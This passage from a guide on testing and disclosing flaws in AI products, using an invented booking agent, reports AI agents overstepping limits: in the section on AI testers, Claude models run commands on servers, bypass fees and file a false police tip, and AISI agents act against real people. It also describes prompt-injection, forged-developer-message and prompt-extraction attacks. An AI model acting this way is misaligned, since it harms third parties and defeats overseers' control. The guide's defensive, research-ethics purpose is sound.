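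Some safe harbours also let the company decide whether its own promise applies. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, and criticised Meta and Anthropic for reserving sole discretion over what counts as good faith. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 still protects only people who acted in good faith "in our sole determination". A company that abused such a clause would soon lose researchers' trust, but that wouldn't protect the first person it sued. HackerOne's approach is fairer, but it only refers the two sides to accepted practice and doesn't name anyone to settle a disagreement.

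A safe harbour also binds only the company that gives it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it protects against civil claims but not criminal charges. The company's consent still makes a computer-crime charge much harder to prove, but it gives researchers less protection against other companies whose systems the test affects. GitHub warns researchers that its promise cannot bind third parties, and a product like the booking agent depends on several third parties.

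### The booking agent's chain of permission

Suppose the booking company publishes a safe harbour for "our product". It can give full permission only for the parts it controls.

| Part of the product | Can the company permit an attack on it? | How a tester can stay within bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat page, server program, system prompt and the code of the tools | Yes | Follow the company's rules |
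| Rented model | Only as far as the provider's terms allow | Read those terms, or ask the company to check |
| Cloud host's own systems | No | Stay inside the booking company's account |
| Outside calendar and email services | No | Use them normally, with the tester's own calendars and addresses |
| Practices' calendars and their clients' details | No, unless the practice agrees | Use invented practices and appointments |

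The test with two trial accounts fits within these limits because it uses the calendar service normally. If the attack succeeds, the flaw is in the company's code and the exposed data belongs to the tester, so neither the calendar service nor any real practice needs to give special permission.

Sending thousands of confirmations to see whether the agent has a limit would be different. The booking company may not mind, but the email service has to carry the messages and may suspend the company for spam.

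When a product runs on a cloud host, whether the company's permission is enough depends on whose flaw the tester is using. The second company in the Casco test had mistakenly given the token too many permissions, and the database held the company's own data, so the company could have authorized a search for that weakness. It could not have authorized an attack on the host's own software, which might have exposed other businesses that rent machines from it.

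The company also can't consent on behalf of its customers. A physiotherapist who shared clients' names and appointment times with the company so that clients could book probably never agreed to let researchers read them. A safe harbour doesn't necessarily settle whether such access counts as a data breach. IBM promises not to treat good-faith research as a breach. HackerOne suggests that clear authorization may help to distinguish the two under some privacy laws, but it acknowledges that the law is uncertain, and a regulator may disagree with the company.

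The tester has no account with the model provider, so hostile messages reach the model through the booking company's account. If the provider decides those messages violate its terms, it could suspend the account, and every practice would lose its booking page. The company should therefore read the provider's terms before inviting anyone to attack the agent.

### What the large model providers allow

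The providers' policies mainly cover their own products, so they don't fully answer the booking company's question. They do show which kinds of testing a provider has agreed to protect.

Anthropic treats software flaws and model behaviour separately. Its bounty for infrastructure and code excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, although Anthropic welcomes reports about them by email. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. The policy also excludes third-party systems, even if they run under an Anthropic web address. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites attacks on the models, but researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

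A tester who attacks Claude through the booking agent therefore can't rely on Anthropic's general safe harbour. Whether the test breaches a contract depends on the usage terms that the booking company accepted, not on this exclusion. Anthropic invites people who are unsure whether their research fits its policy to ask before they start, and the booking company could ask on the tester's behalf.

OpenAI has become more receptive to reports about model behaviour. When Piao and colleagues studied its policy, it sent such reports to a separate channel without rewards, arguing that model problems are not individual flaws it can fix directly. In March 2026, it launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks in its products, even if they don't qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). A start-up's booking agent isn't an OpenAI product merely because it uses an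 OpenAI model, so the new programme may not cover it.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises OpenAI for not showing which reports it has accepted and why. It also describes a separate OpenAI bounty for jailbreaks on biological topics. That bounty covered only GPT-5.5 in one desktop product, lasted about three months and required an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Programmes this narrow give very few people permission to test.

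Google and Microsoft were among the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues classed as active supporters of AI reports. Google had a separate programme for abuse risks but excluded jailbreaks, and Microsoft published a table for rating the severity of AI flaws. Of the model providers in the study, 48% mentioned AI in their disclosure policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. A tester may therefore find that a product's maker has no rules even though the provider of its model has clear ones.

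Piao and colleagues recommend that companies which build on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the provider or say which AI services they use and link to those services' disclosure policies. The booking company could do the second in two lines on its website. A tester who finds that the calendar tool opens any calendar the model names should report it to the booking company, which can fix its own code. A prompt that makes the rented model obey any stranger may affect many other products, so the tester should also report it to the provider. When a flaw involves several AI services, Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to every affected organisation, and promises never to try to restrict those reports.

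## What rules keep a test on a live product from doing harm?

A tester with the company's full permission can still email a stranger, take the last free appointment or run up a bill. Rules of engagement, the written conditions of a test, exist to prevent this. They set the scope, the hours, the people to call and what happens to any data the tester sees. A tester who has no agreement with the company can write the same kind of rules alone and follow them. Doing so makes the tester decide in advance where to stop, though it doesn't make an illegal test legal.

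### One page for the booking agent

Suppose a founder of the booking company and an outside tester agree on a two-hour test. Their rules could look like this:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether a client of one practice can see or change another practice's calendar, or make the agent email the wrong person |
| In scope | The chat page (exact address), the company's server program, the system prompt, the calendar tool and the email tool |
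| Out of scope | The model provider, the cloud host, the outside calendar and email services, and every real practice |
| Accounts | Two trial practices, "Redtest A" and "Redtest B", with invented appointments and two email addresses that the tester owns |
| Banned methods | Flooding the service; guessing passwords; deceiving staff or clients; changing anything outside the trial accounts; leaving instructions where another customer's agent could read them; using any password or key that turns up |
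| Limits | 200 messages, at most five a minute and 20 per conversation; $10 of model use; ten emails; ten bookings |
| Hours | Tuesday, 7 to 9 a.m., Boston time |
| Contact | The founder's and the tester's mobile numbers, both switched on until 10 a.m. |
| Log | Time, account, exact text, reply and tool action for every message; the company gets a copy the same day |
| Data | No copies of real people's data; if any appears, the tester notes only the record's ID and the time. The tester deletes the log 30 days after a successful retest |
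| After proving a flaw | Record it, stop using it, and move on to a different target |
| End of the test | Time runs out, a limit is reached, either side says stop, a real person's data or a working key appears, or the service behaves in a way neither side expected |

Both sides should write down the terms of a test, even those that seem obvious. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

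The odd names of the trial accounts help the founder tell the test from a real attack that happens to start the same morning.

The rules limit messages because the company pays for each one. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and each message in a conversation costs more than the last because the server resends the whole conversation every time. Suppose the system prompt and tool descriptions take up 3,000 tokens and each exchange adds 500. The kth message then uses 3,000 + 500k tokens, so one conversation of 100 messages uses about 2.8 million tokens, while ten conversations of ten messages use only 575,000. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the long conversation costs about $8.50 and the ten short ones cost about $1.70 in total. A careless automated tester is a bigger worry, because sending one message a second for two hours, in conversations of 100 messages,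 would cost about $610.

Using up the company's quota with its model provider may do more harm than running up its bill. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, looked at 200 websites that had installed a chatbot plug-in. A chatbot was visible on 162 of them, but 37 of those didn't work, 13 of them because the site had used up its quota with OpenAI. If a tester uses up the booking company's quota, the booking page stops working for every practice. If possible, the company should give the trial accounts their own access key to the model, with its own spending cap.

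Testing at seven in the morning is a compromise, because few clients are booking then and the founder is awake. A test at three would disturb even fewer people, but nobody would be there to notice if it went wrong.

The tester keeps a log because the company's own records may not show the attack. Eight of the plug-ins that Kaya and colleagues studied let a visitor forge earlier parts of the conversation, and none of the eight showed the site's owner any sign of it. Under the rule on data, the tester keeps only the ID of an exposed record, because the company may have to tell the person concerned and would need the ID to find them.

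The ban on using found keys is the one testers are most tempted to break. A key in a settings file looks like part of the product, but the tester doesn't know everything it gives access to, and often the company doesn't either.

### Prove access, then stop

The central rule for testing a live product is to prove access and then stop. Deciding when the tester has proved access is hard, because they can nearly always go one step further and make the report more impressive. It helps to ask what the company would still have doubted if the tester had stopped one step earlier, and whether the company could have settled that doubt itself.

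Brandel's first case, in which a user ID from a demonstration video opened a stranger's record, clearly fails this test, because two test accounts would have been enough to convince the company. When Brandel later presented the case, the slide showed a co-founder's ID instead of the stranger's. A co-founder's account would also have worked just as well in the original experiment.

The database case is less clear-cut, because each step revealed something new. The agent ran code it should have blocked, the machine exposed a token, and the token gave access to a database of customer data. Brandel says in the talk that the team could also list the token's permissions. That would have been a good place to stop, because the list shows which services the token was meant to reach and contains no customer data. The company might still have doubted whether the token worked on the customer tables, since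 a cloud database can have further access rules, but its engineers could have checked that in minutes. If Brandel's team had permission to check this itself, it could have queried only the table names. Brandel doesn't say what the team's query returned.

Earlier in that case, Brandel also went too far by having the agent blank out the security checks in the file that enforced them. If other customers' code ran on the same machine, those customers lost the protection too until somebody restored it. Writing a harmless new file in the same folder would have shown that the agent could write there.

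The testers in the third case had clearly thought about the problem. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob describe how their security firm, Hacktron, reached OpenAI's internal code on 25 July 2026. They started from OpenAI's help forum, which is hosted by another company, Discourse. A flaw in how the forum handled uploaded images let them run code on its server. A second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-in system, let them get from the forum into the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in there, including several OpenAI employees. To prove that they could reach the internal code without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's account to open a change request, a proposal to alter the code that others must approve before it takes effect.

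A change request is better proof of access than a copied file, because OpenAI could find it in its own records and the testers learned very little from it. But opening a change request still writes to one of the company's most sensitive systems under an employee's name, and it can trigger automatic checks and notify colleagues.

The timeline makes the last step hard to justify. Hacktron sent its first report to OpenAI's bounty programme by 10:00 UTC, after confirming that the problem crossed from one product to another. The team entered employees' accounts and opened the change request later, between 13:30 and 15:30, and then stopped. Anyone who logged in to the forum was at risk, so a team member could have demonstrated the takeover on their own ChatGPT account. OpenAI would then have had to find out which employees had connected their accounts to the internal code, which it was far better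 placed to do than Hacktron.

The team could have proved the image flaw on the copy of the forum software it was already examining. That would have left some doubt about whether the live forum ran the same version, and a private copy could not have exposed the flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system. So there was a case for some live testing, but the forum was out of bounds. OpenAI paid $6,500 but said that its programme explicitly excluded the forum and that the award was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, "not the actions against Discourse".

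Testers would reply that companies don't take small proofs seriously. An engineer who hears that one test account can read another may file the report under minor bugs, whereas a change request in the company's own code gets attention at once. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49 that evening, about seven hours after Hacktron stopped, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have moved more slowly on the first report alone. But a tester who has already contacted the company and believes the flaw reaches employee accounts can say so and ask to demonstrate it on one the company chooses. This takes a few hours and removes most of the objection.

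### Actions that nobody can take back

Testers reading more data than they need is an old problem in security testing. AI agents add another, because a successful attack may make the agent take a real action.

| What the agent does | What remains afterwards | A safer proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an email | The recipient has read it | Send it to an address the tester owns |
| Makes or cancels a booking | A client who saw no free hour has gone elsewhere | Use an invented practice's calendar |
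| Takes or refunds a payment | Fees and fraud alerts, even if the money comes back | Use the payment service's test mode, or stop before the final confirmation |
| Saves text in shared memory | Replies the agent has already based on it | Save a harmless sentence in a trial account's own memory |

A test on a live product can harm people who have no connection with it. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to book a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym's software was supposed to allow. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which the user had not asked it to do. This happened in ordinary use, but a tester probing a physiotherapist's booking agent could easily do the same to a patient, and putting the patient back on the list would not help once the appointment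 had passed.

Planted text is the hardest of these to clean up, because the tester may not know where it has gone. Fifteen of the 17 plug-ins studied by Kaya and colleagues automatically gather text from the website, including customer reviews as well as the shop's own pages. An instruction hidden in a review can resurface weeks later in a conversation with a shopper. Most of these plug-ins don't show the owner which stored text a reply came from, so an owner who knows something is wrong may still struggle to find the planted sentence.

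Kaya and colleagues therefore planted nothing on real websites. They took 100 online shops that used the same popular plug-in, found 36 that displayed customer reviews, and asked each of those shops' chatbots about a complaint already in the reviews. Thirteen replied with details from the reviews. These replies prove that outsiders' text reaches the model, but not that the model would obey an instruction in that text, which the researchers tested on their own system.

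They also avoided asking live chatbots what their tools do, because the question might set one off. Instead, they read the code of the web pages, where one plug-in revealed its active tools. Without sending a message, they counted 144 chatbots with active tools, 40 of them connected to the scheduling service Calendly.

### Testing one's own copy

A tester who can install the product does not need live customers. Kaya and colleagues chose seven chatbot plug-ins made for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and ten commercial ones that work on any site. Their scan of the web found these 17 plug-ins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 by April 2025. They set up each plug-in on a website of their own, filled it with product pages copied from well-known shops, and watched what the browser and the chatbot sent each other.

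That was enough to find the forgery flaw in eight plug-ins, which about 8,000 websites used. The visitor's browser sends back the whole conversation with each new message, and the plug-in doesn't check whether the visitor has altered it. An attacker can therefore insert a message that appears to come from the developer, and models are trained to trust developers' messages more than visitors' messages.

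The researchers then built a simulated water-bottle shop to measure how much the flaw helps an attacker, using 11 models and ten tries for each combination of attack and settings. In one attack, the chatbot had to post a suspicious link in a chat channel that a whole company reads. Trying that on a stranger's business would be irresponsible, but a simulated test harms no one and can be repeated hundreds of times. The simulation also showed that a stricter system prompt helped against one attack but not another. With a forged developer message, OpenAI's models did an unrelated coding task in 9.8 of 10 tries on average under a lax system prompt, and in 2.4 under one that expressly forbade coding. Under the same stricter wording, the attack on the chat channel succeeded in 6 of 10 tries, up from 3.

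A private copy can't show how real companies set up their products, so Kaya and colleagues used the forgery flaw on 300 live chatbots to find out what system prompts people write. Asking for the prompt worked in 1% of cases, and a forged message worked in about 55%. By combining the methods, they extracted prompts from 219 chatbots, or 73%. Three-quarters of those prompts were close to a standard template and contained nothing sensitive.

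The idea of the smallest sufficient proof also applies to surveys. A test of one chatbot on the researchers' own site had already proved the flaw, so the other 300 served only to estimate how common certain prompts and leaks are. The 95% margin of error on the 73% figure is about 5 percentage points. With 100 chatbots it would have been about 9, which seems accurate enough for most of the paper's conclusions and would have spared 200 websites from testing.

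Even so, Kaya and colleagues left some of the most important parts untested. Their scan found 42 chatbots with tools that developers had built themselves, for jobs such as looking up orders. They thought these tools were likely targets but did not test them, because that would have required invasive probing. These tools most resemble the booking agent's calendar tool, where missing checks do the most damage. For the ten commercial plug-ins, the researchers' "own" installation still relied on the vendor's live servers, so they had only a private account on somebody else's service.

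Nobody outside the booking company can install its agent. The company could make a copy with invented practices, and should do so to test risky attacks, such as running code or planting text in memory. But the copy may lack a mistake that an attacker could exploit in the live product. At Jack & Jill, for example, the takeover depended on a test mode that somebody had left on in the live product.

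### When the tester is an AI agent

An AI tester that reaches a stranger's calendar may carry on, whereas a human would usually notice that the test now involves a real person's data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that the company's model, Claude, took on real websites. Claude exploited simple software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. These actions happened during internal evaluations and everyday work, not tests of a customer's product, and an agent told to attack would have more reason to do the same.

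In the best-known case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

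The website marked the tip as spam and didn't forward it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and informed the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Any list of bans can fail the way these instructions did, because its author has to anticipate every harmful action. A list of permitted actions is safer because a model restricted to reading pages and typing into one chat window can't send a tip to the police, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

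Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, where Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". One model needed a university's scientific tool but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file, had the script return its own code, spotted a flaw in that code and used it to run commands on the server. Another took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying the fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

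An incident at Britain's AISI was more serious and closer to red-teaming. In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models with internet access and their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a volunteer maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

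Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 it made in total. The causes also apply to commercial AI testers, but the rate doesn't, because those testers run under different conditions and most of the actions came from a single long episode. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits. Nobody was watching live, so the activity, which began on 25 July, continued until a general security alarm detected it on 28 July.

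False instructions played a part in four other incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude broke into real companies' systems after being told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Logs existed for all four cases, but the first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a batch. Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, only after a further search in August.

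These cases suggest some additions to the booking agent's page if the tester is an AI agent:

- The tester's machine can connect only to the addresses in scope. The network enforces this, so a persistent model can't talk itself out of it.
- The instructions list what the agent may do, and state truthfully that the product is live and has real customers.
- "No flaw found" counts as a good result. A model that believes it must succeed has a reason to leave the scope.
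- A separate program checks every action before it happens. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.
- A person watches the run, can stop it at once, and reads the log the same day.
- Each run starts with fresh accounts, and the tester removes whatever the last one left. In the AISI incident, one agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used.

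Restricting an AI tester's network access is not enough when the target is itself an agent. A tester that can reach only the booking page can still get the booking agent to email anyone. The company has to prevent this by letting the trial accounts send email only to the tester's two addresses.

It is still unclear how well the automatic checks work. When Anthropic tested its newer tooling on the cases in its October report, the tooling blocked all of them, but the company already knew about those cases. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring works. AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Someone testing a live product can't cut off access this way, so for now an AI tester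 should probably work on a copy, and a person should repeat the final proof on the live product.

### Can an uninvited test be ethical?

University researchers have had written principles for this kind of work since 2012, when the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report. It adapts the ethics of medical and behavioural research to computer research, under four headings:

- **Respect for persons:** people should take part by informed consent, and those who can't give it deserve protection.
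- **Beneficence:** researchers should weigh likely harms against benefits and reduce the harms.
- **Justice:** the burdens shouldn't fall on one group while another benefits.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for the results.

Security conferences apply similar ideas to submitted papers. USENIX Security, one of the largest, requires each paper to discuss ethics and can reject papers on ethical grounds. But this review happens after the experiment, and it doesn't cover start-ups that publish on their own blogs, as Casco and Hacktron did.

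A dispute over the Linux operating system showed how much formal review can miss. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code changes to Linux's volunteer maintainers to see whether they would notice. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on human beings. The maintainers, who had spent time reviewing the changes, disagreed. In 2021 a leading maintainer barred the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew a paper that a major conference had accepted.

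Defenders of uninvited testing point out that the people at risk are usually the customers, and that a company can refuse permission just to avoid embarrassment. A study limited to companies that agreed would also mostly cover careful ones. Even in research on people, American rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise.

The word "minimal" is the weak point in that argument, because an outsider doesn't know what a tool will do until it runs. The Philadelphia tip came from a task that looked harmless. The burden is also uneven, since five people may lose a day finding out whether an attack was real while the tester gets a publication or new customers. And commercial testers exempt themselves, whereas a waiver comes from a board with no stake in the result.

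Letting people opt out of a study protects only those who know about it. Kaya and colleagues put contact details in every request to the 300 chatbots and ran a web page explaining the study. But this plug-in sends visitors' messages to its maker's servers, so most website owners probably never saw the contact details. The researchers also kept the data within the team, made no lasting changes beyond log entries, and reported the flaw through the plug-in maker's bounty programme.

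A limited uninvited test can still meet most of these principles. A tester who opens two trial accounts, sends a few dozen messages, tries to read one invented appointment and tells the company the same day puts almost no burden on anyone, although in Britain the attempt may still be a crime. Opening a stranger's record doesn't meet them, even if the company invited the test, because the company has no right to offer that record.

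## How do you report a flaw to a company with no security staff?

Many reports get no answer, even from well-funded companies. In November 2025, the *Exposure Report* from Wiz, which sells cloud security software, described a search of GitHub for credentials leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. The search included old versions of code, deleted copies and employees' personal projects. Of the companies with a presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one key, token or other credential that Wiz could verify. One had no public code and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation, so the leak was probably in somebody's personal project. At another company, a token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models.

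Almost half of Wiz's reports either failed to reach the company or got no response. Wiz doesn't say how many reports it sent, but the sample is small, since 65% of at most 50 companies is no more than 32. LangChain and ElevenLabs, two of the companies that did respond, fixed their leaks promptly.

The makers of email agents responded even less often. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, for applications that let a model handle email. They found 104 candidates and kept the 63 that worked with a test mailbox. Their attack is an email that describes a made-up fault in the mailbox and presents what the attacker wants, such as a copy of private messages, as part of the repair. An agent that treats the email as genuine carries out the request so that it can continue its user's task. In 480 controlled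 trials, the attack worked 74% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for four standard prompt injections.

The researchers then tried the attack on all 63 applications with each of six models, using their own mailboxes and invented private emails. The attack extracted the data in all 378 combinations, after 1.84 attempts on average. They counted attempts until the first success, so the result shows that every application is vulnerable, but not that every malicious email works.

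They reported the problem to the makers of the 63 applications and of four frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 application makers did. The reports had led to 16 identifiers in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws, by the time the paper came out, but the flaws were still unfixed. Wu and colleagues built a prototype that checks with the mail service whether the claimed fault is real and whether the proposed action fits the user's task. It stopped the attack in all 480 trials.

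*The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of ordinary web services, shows where reports get lost. It identified 177 services that exposed customers' personal data through links in text messages. Only five had a section on security policy, and at one of those, the key for encrypting reports had expired nearly three years earlier. The researchers found no usable contact for 27 services and reported to the other 150, including steps to reproduce the flaw and a video or other evidence. They got 18 responses and seven repairs. They then telephoned some of the services that hadn't reacted within 30 days and reached four more teams. One company said it was "overwhelmed with the volume of scam bug reports" and had mistaken theirs for one.

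### What has made owners respond

Researchers have run experiments on this problem for about a decade, usually by telling thousands of website owners about a simple fault and checking whether it disappears. In early 2017, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues emailed the owners of more than 20,000 sites that ran outdated software or exposed their source code (*Didn't You Hear Me?*). Maass, Stöver and colleagues contacted about 4,000 German website owners whose use of Google Analytics broke privacy law (*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, 2020). *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) compared letters with emails about several faults, including leaked databases.

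| Experiment | More effective message | Less effective message | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues, exposed source code | Email with a link to the full report: 25.8% fixed | Email that only asked whom to contact: 20.4% | 13.0% |
| Maass and colleagues | Letter from legal researchers about a breach of the law: 76.3% | Email from computer scientists about privacy: 33.9% | 9.2% |
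| *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* | Letter: 59.0% | Email: 40.0% | 4.3% |

Letters did better than emails in both comparisons. The gap in the German experiment looks larger than the effect of paper alone, because the two messages also differed in sender and content. Across all senders and contents, 44% of owners who got a letter had fixed the fault before any reminder went out, compared with 34% of those who got an email. Content made a bigger difference, with 50% of owners acting on a message that mentioned possible fines and 30% on one that mentioned only visitors' privacy.

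A tester should be careful about copying the message that mentioned fines, because the same sentence could easily sound like a threat from a stranger who has just broken into the product. The message came from universities or private citizens who wanted nothing, and some owners still threatened legal action or tried to bill the researchers for their time, though far more wrote to thank them.

Distrust was the most common theme in what owners later told Stock and colleagues. Several had suspected that the link to the report was a trap. Bounty hunters had "hounded" one owner for payment, and another said that such warnings usually turn out to be "a veiled sales pitch". Digitally signing the email didn't lead to more repairs. In the German experiment, 32 owners checked that the message was genuine, often by looking up the sender's contact details themselves. It therefore helps if testers are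 easy to find under their own names.

It is less clear how much the first message should contain. The short email that only asked for the right contact got slightly more people to read the report than the email with a link, but no more of them fixed the fault. The differences between the emails were small enough to be chance. Stock and colleagues also cite *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016), which found that detailed messages led to more repairs.

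Letters and phone calls can reach some owners who ignore emailed reports. Stock and colleagues contacted some of these owners again. Among those with exposed source code, 7 of 30 read the report after a letter and 5 of 20 after a phone call, but none of the 48 who got another email did. The researchers concluded that this follow-up took too much time, since 364 contacts took about 60 hours. That would be a problem for someone notifying thousands of sites, but someone reporting a single flaw to one company would need only about ten minutes per contact.

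Most of these owners only had to change a setting or install an update, while the booking company must change its program. The percentages therefore don't apply to it, but founders probably ignore messages for much the same reasons.

### Whom to contact, and what to tell them

A tester should start with the people who can fix the flaw and widen the circle only if they don't answer.

| Step | Contact | What to send |
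|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address in the company's security.txt file | The full report |
| 2 | The address or form on its disclosure policy page | The full report |
| 3 | A founder, by company email, phone or professional network | A short first message, then the report once the founder has replied from a company address |
| 4 | An investor or the company's accelerator | A request to put the tester in touch with a founder, with nothing about the flaw |
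| 5 | The cloud host or model provider | The same request, with details only if the flaw is in the provider's own system |
| 6 | A national response team or similar coordinator | The full report |

More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel, so the search at a very small company will often reach the third step within minutes. Guessing an address such as security@ followed by the company's domain is unreliable, since 85% of the emails that Stock and colleagues sent to such addresses bounced. Emails to the general info@ address bounced 62% of the time. At an AI company, an AI agent may also answer the general inbox, and it could close the ticket before anyone reads it or even act on an attack quoted in the report.

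Founders are easier to reach than their job titles suggest, and in a company of five, a founder either wrote the calendar tool or works closely with the person who did. A professional networking site is a good place to find founders but a poor place to send them a report, because anyone can create a profile in a founder's name. The tester can solve this by first asking the founder to reply from the company's email domain.

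An investor usually has the founder's mobile number and a reason to pass a message on. But telling the investor about the flaw would reveal it to people who can't fix it, and could affect the company's funding. A founder who learns that a stranger has described the flaw to investors will reasonably feel threatened.

Hosting providers are unlikely to press the company to fix the flaw on the tester's behalf. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that many hosts do not closely monitor abuse or make customers fix problems, partly because they have so many customers. A host that does act may suspend the site, which would take down the booking page for every practice. The model provider can't repair the company's calendar tool either.

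A response team is a public or semi-public body that passes reports to the companies concerned and helps to settle disagreements. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, accepts reports about any company's software and lets people report anonymously. Such teams come last because direct contact has often worked better. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) cites an experiment in which notices sent straight to the people responsible led to more repairs than notices sent through response teams, and Stock and colleagues say that many intermediaries never forwarded the information. But *Don't Get Hijacked* also reports a later indirect campaign that fixed 98% of the affected domains and 54% of the servers behind them. The servers left unfixed must have handled very few domains, so reaching the large operators was enough to fix nearly all the domains.

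Local law can change the order of reporting. A tester who relies on the Belgian or Portuguese protection for researchers must tell the national cybersecurity centre almost immediately, whether or not the company answers.

Two or three working days is usually long enough to wait at each step, and the wait should be shorter if somebody seems to be exploiting the flaw already. The tester should record the date of each attempt and the address used, because the company may later say that nobody told it. The physiotherapists whose calendars are exposed also have a strong claim to know. But a warning to dozens of customers will not stay private, so the tester should treat telling them as publishing the flaw.

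### A first message to the booking company

In this invented example, a researcher in Lisbon has run the small uninvited test with two trial accounts and found no security contact for the company. Its website names a founder, Sam, who has never received a security report.

> **Subject: One practice's clients can see another practice's appointments**
>
> Hello Sam,
>
> I'm Joana Reis, a freelance security researcher in Lisbon. If you search for my name, you'll find my website and phone number.
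>
> This morning I found that someone using one practice's chat page can read another practice's appointments, including clients' names. I used two trial practices that I set up myself, called Redtest A and Redtest B, and I saw no real client's data. You can find both accounts in your system, and the chat that shows the problem began at 09:14 UTC today.
>
> Are you the right person to receive the full report? It's about a page long and includes a temporary fix that you could make today. I can also explain it by phone.
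>
> I'm not asking for money and I'm not selling anything.
>
> Joana Reis

The message has no link or attachment. Sam can check it against the company's records before deciding whether to trust the sender, which should address the most common doubt in the surveys. The message describes the harm in words a physiotherapist would understand but doesn't explain how to make the assistant cause it, in case someone else reads the inbox. If Sam doesn't reply within two days, Reis should phone.

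### The full report

> Anyone who can open one practice's chat page can read the names and appointment times of another practice's clients. I found this on Tuesday 3 November 2026, when I sent 31 messages from the chat page of Redtest A between 08:50 and 09:40 UTC. I used only my own two accounts and changed nothing outside them. I kept one screenshot, which shows an invented appointment, and I'll delete it within ten days of your repair. To see the flaw yourself, you can create two trial practices, put an invented appointment for Thursday in the second one's calendar, and copy that practice's ID from the web address of its chat page, where anyone can see it. Then you can open the first practice's chat page, ask for Thursday's appointments and give the copied ID. The assistant agreed and your server returned the appointment in four of my ten tries, so you may need to ask more than once. Today,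 I suggest saving a copy of your server logs, which may show whether anyone else has done this, and then switching off the calendar tool. Clients can type a preferred time, and each practice can confirm it by hand. Please don't rely on telling the assistant to refuse, since it already refuses some of the time. For a permanent fix, the server should choose the calendar from the chat page the client is using and ignore any practice that the model names. After that, the same request should fail every time, and I'm happy to repeat the test for free. I didn't try to change or cancel an appointment in the other calendar, so please check whether that works too. I reported the flaw today to the national cybersecurity centre, as Portuguese law requires, and have told nobody else. I'd like to publish a short description on 1 February 2027 so that other developers can check their own products. If the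 repair will take longer, please tell me why and we can agree on another date. For now, I need only a short reply so that I know this reached you.

Sam needs to know whether to stop other work this afternoon to deal with the flaw. A security team would also expect a severity score and the flaw's formal name, but these wouldn't help Sam. The stopgap is probably the most useful part of the report for Sam, because a permanent repair may take a week and the calendars are open until then. Switching off the tool inconveniences the practices somewhat, and the report explains how they can keep taking bookings without it.

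The fourth step separates the model's behaviour from the server's. Without those figures, Sam might try the request once, get a refusal and conclude that the report was wrong.

A report is also a written admission of what the tester did. Someone who opened a stranger's record or ran code on the server should speak to a lawyer before sending one. Leaving those steps out is a bad idea, because the company may find them in its logs and stop believing the rest of the report. A coordinator that accepts anonymous reports can help, although the company then has nobody to ask if it can't reproduce the problem.

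### The structured alternative

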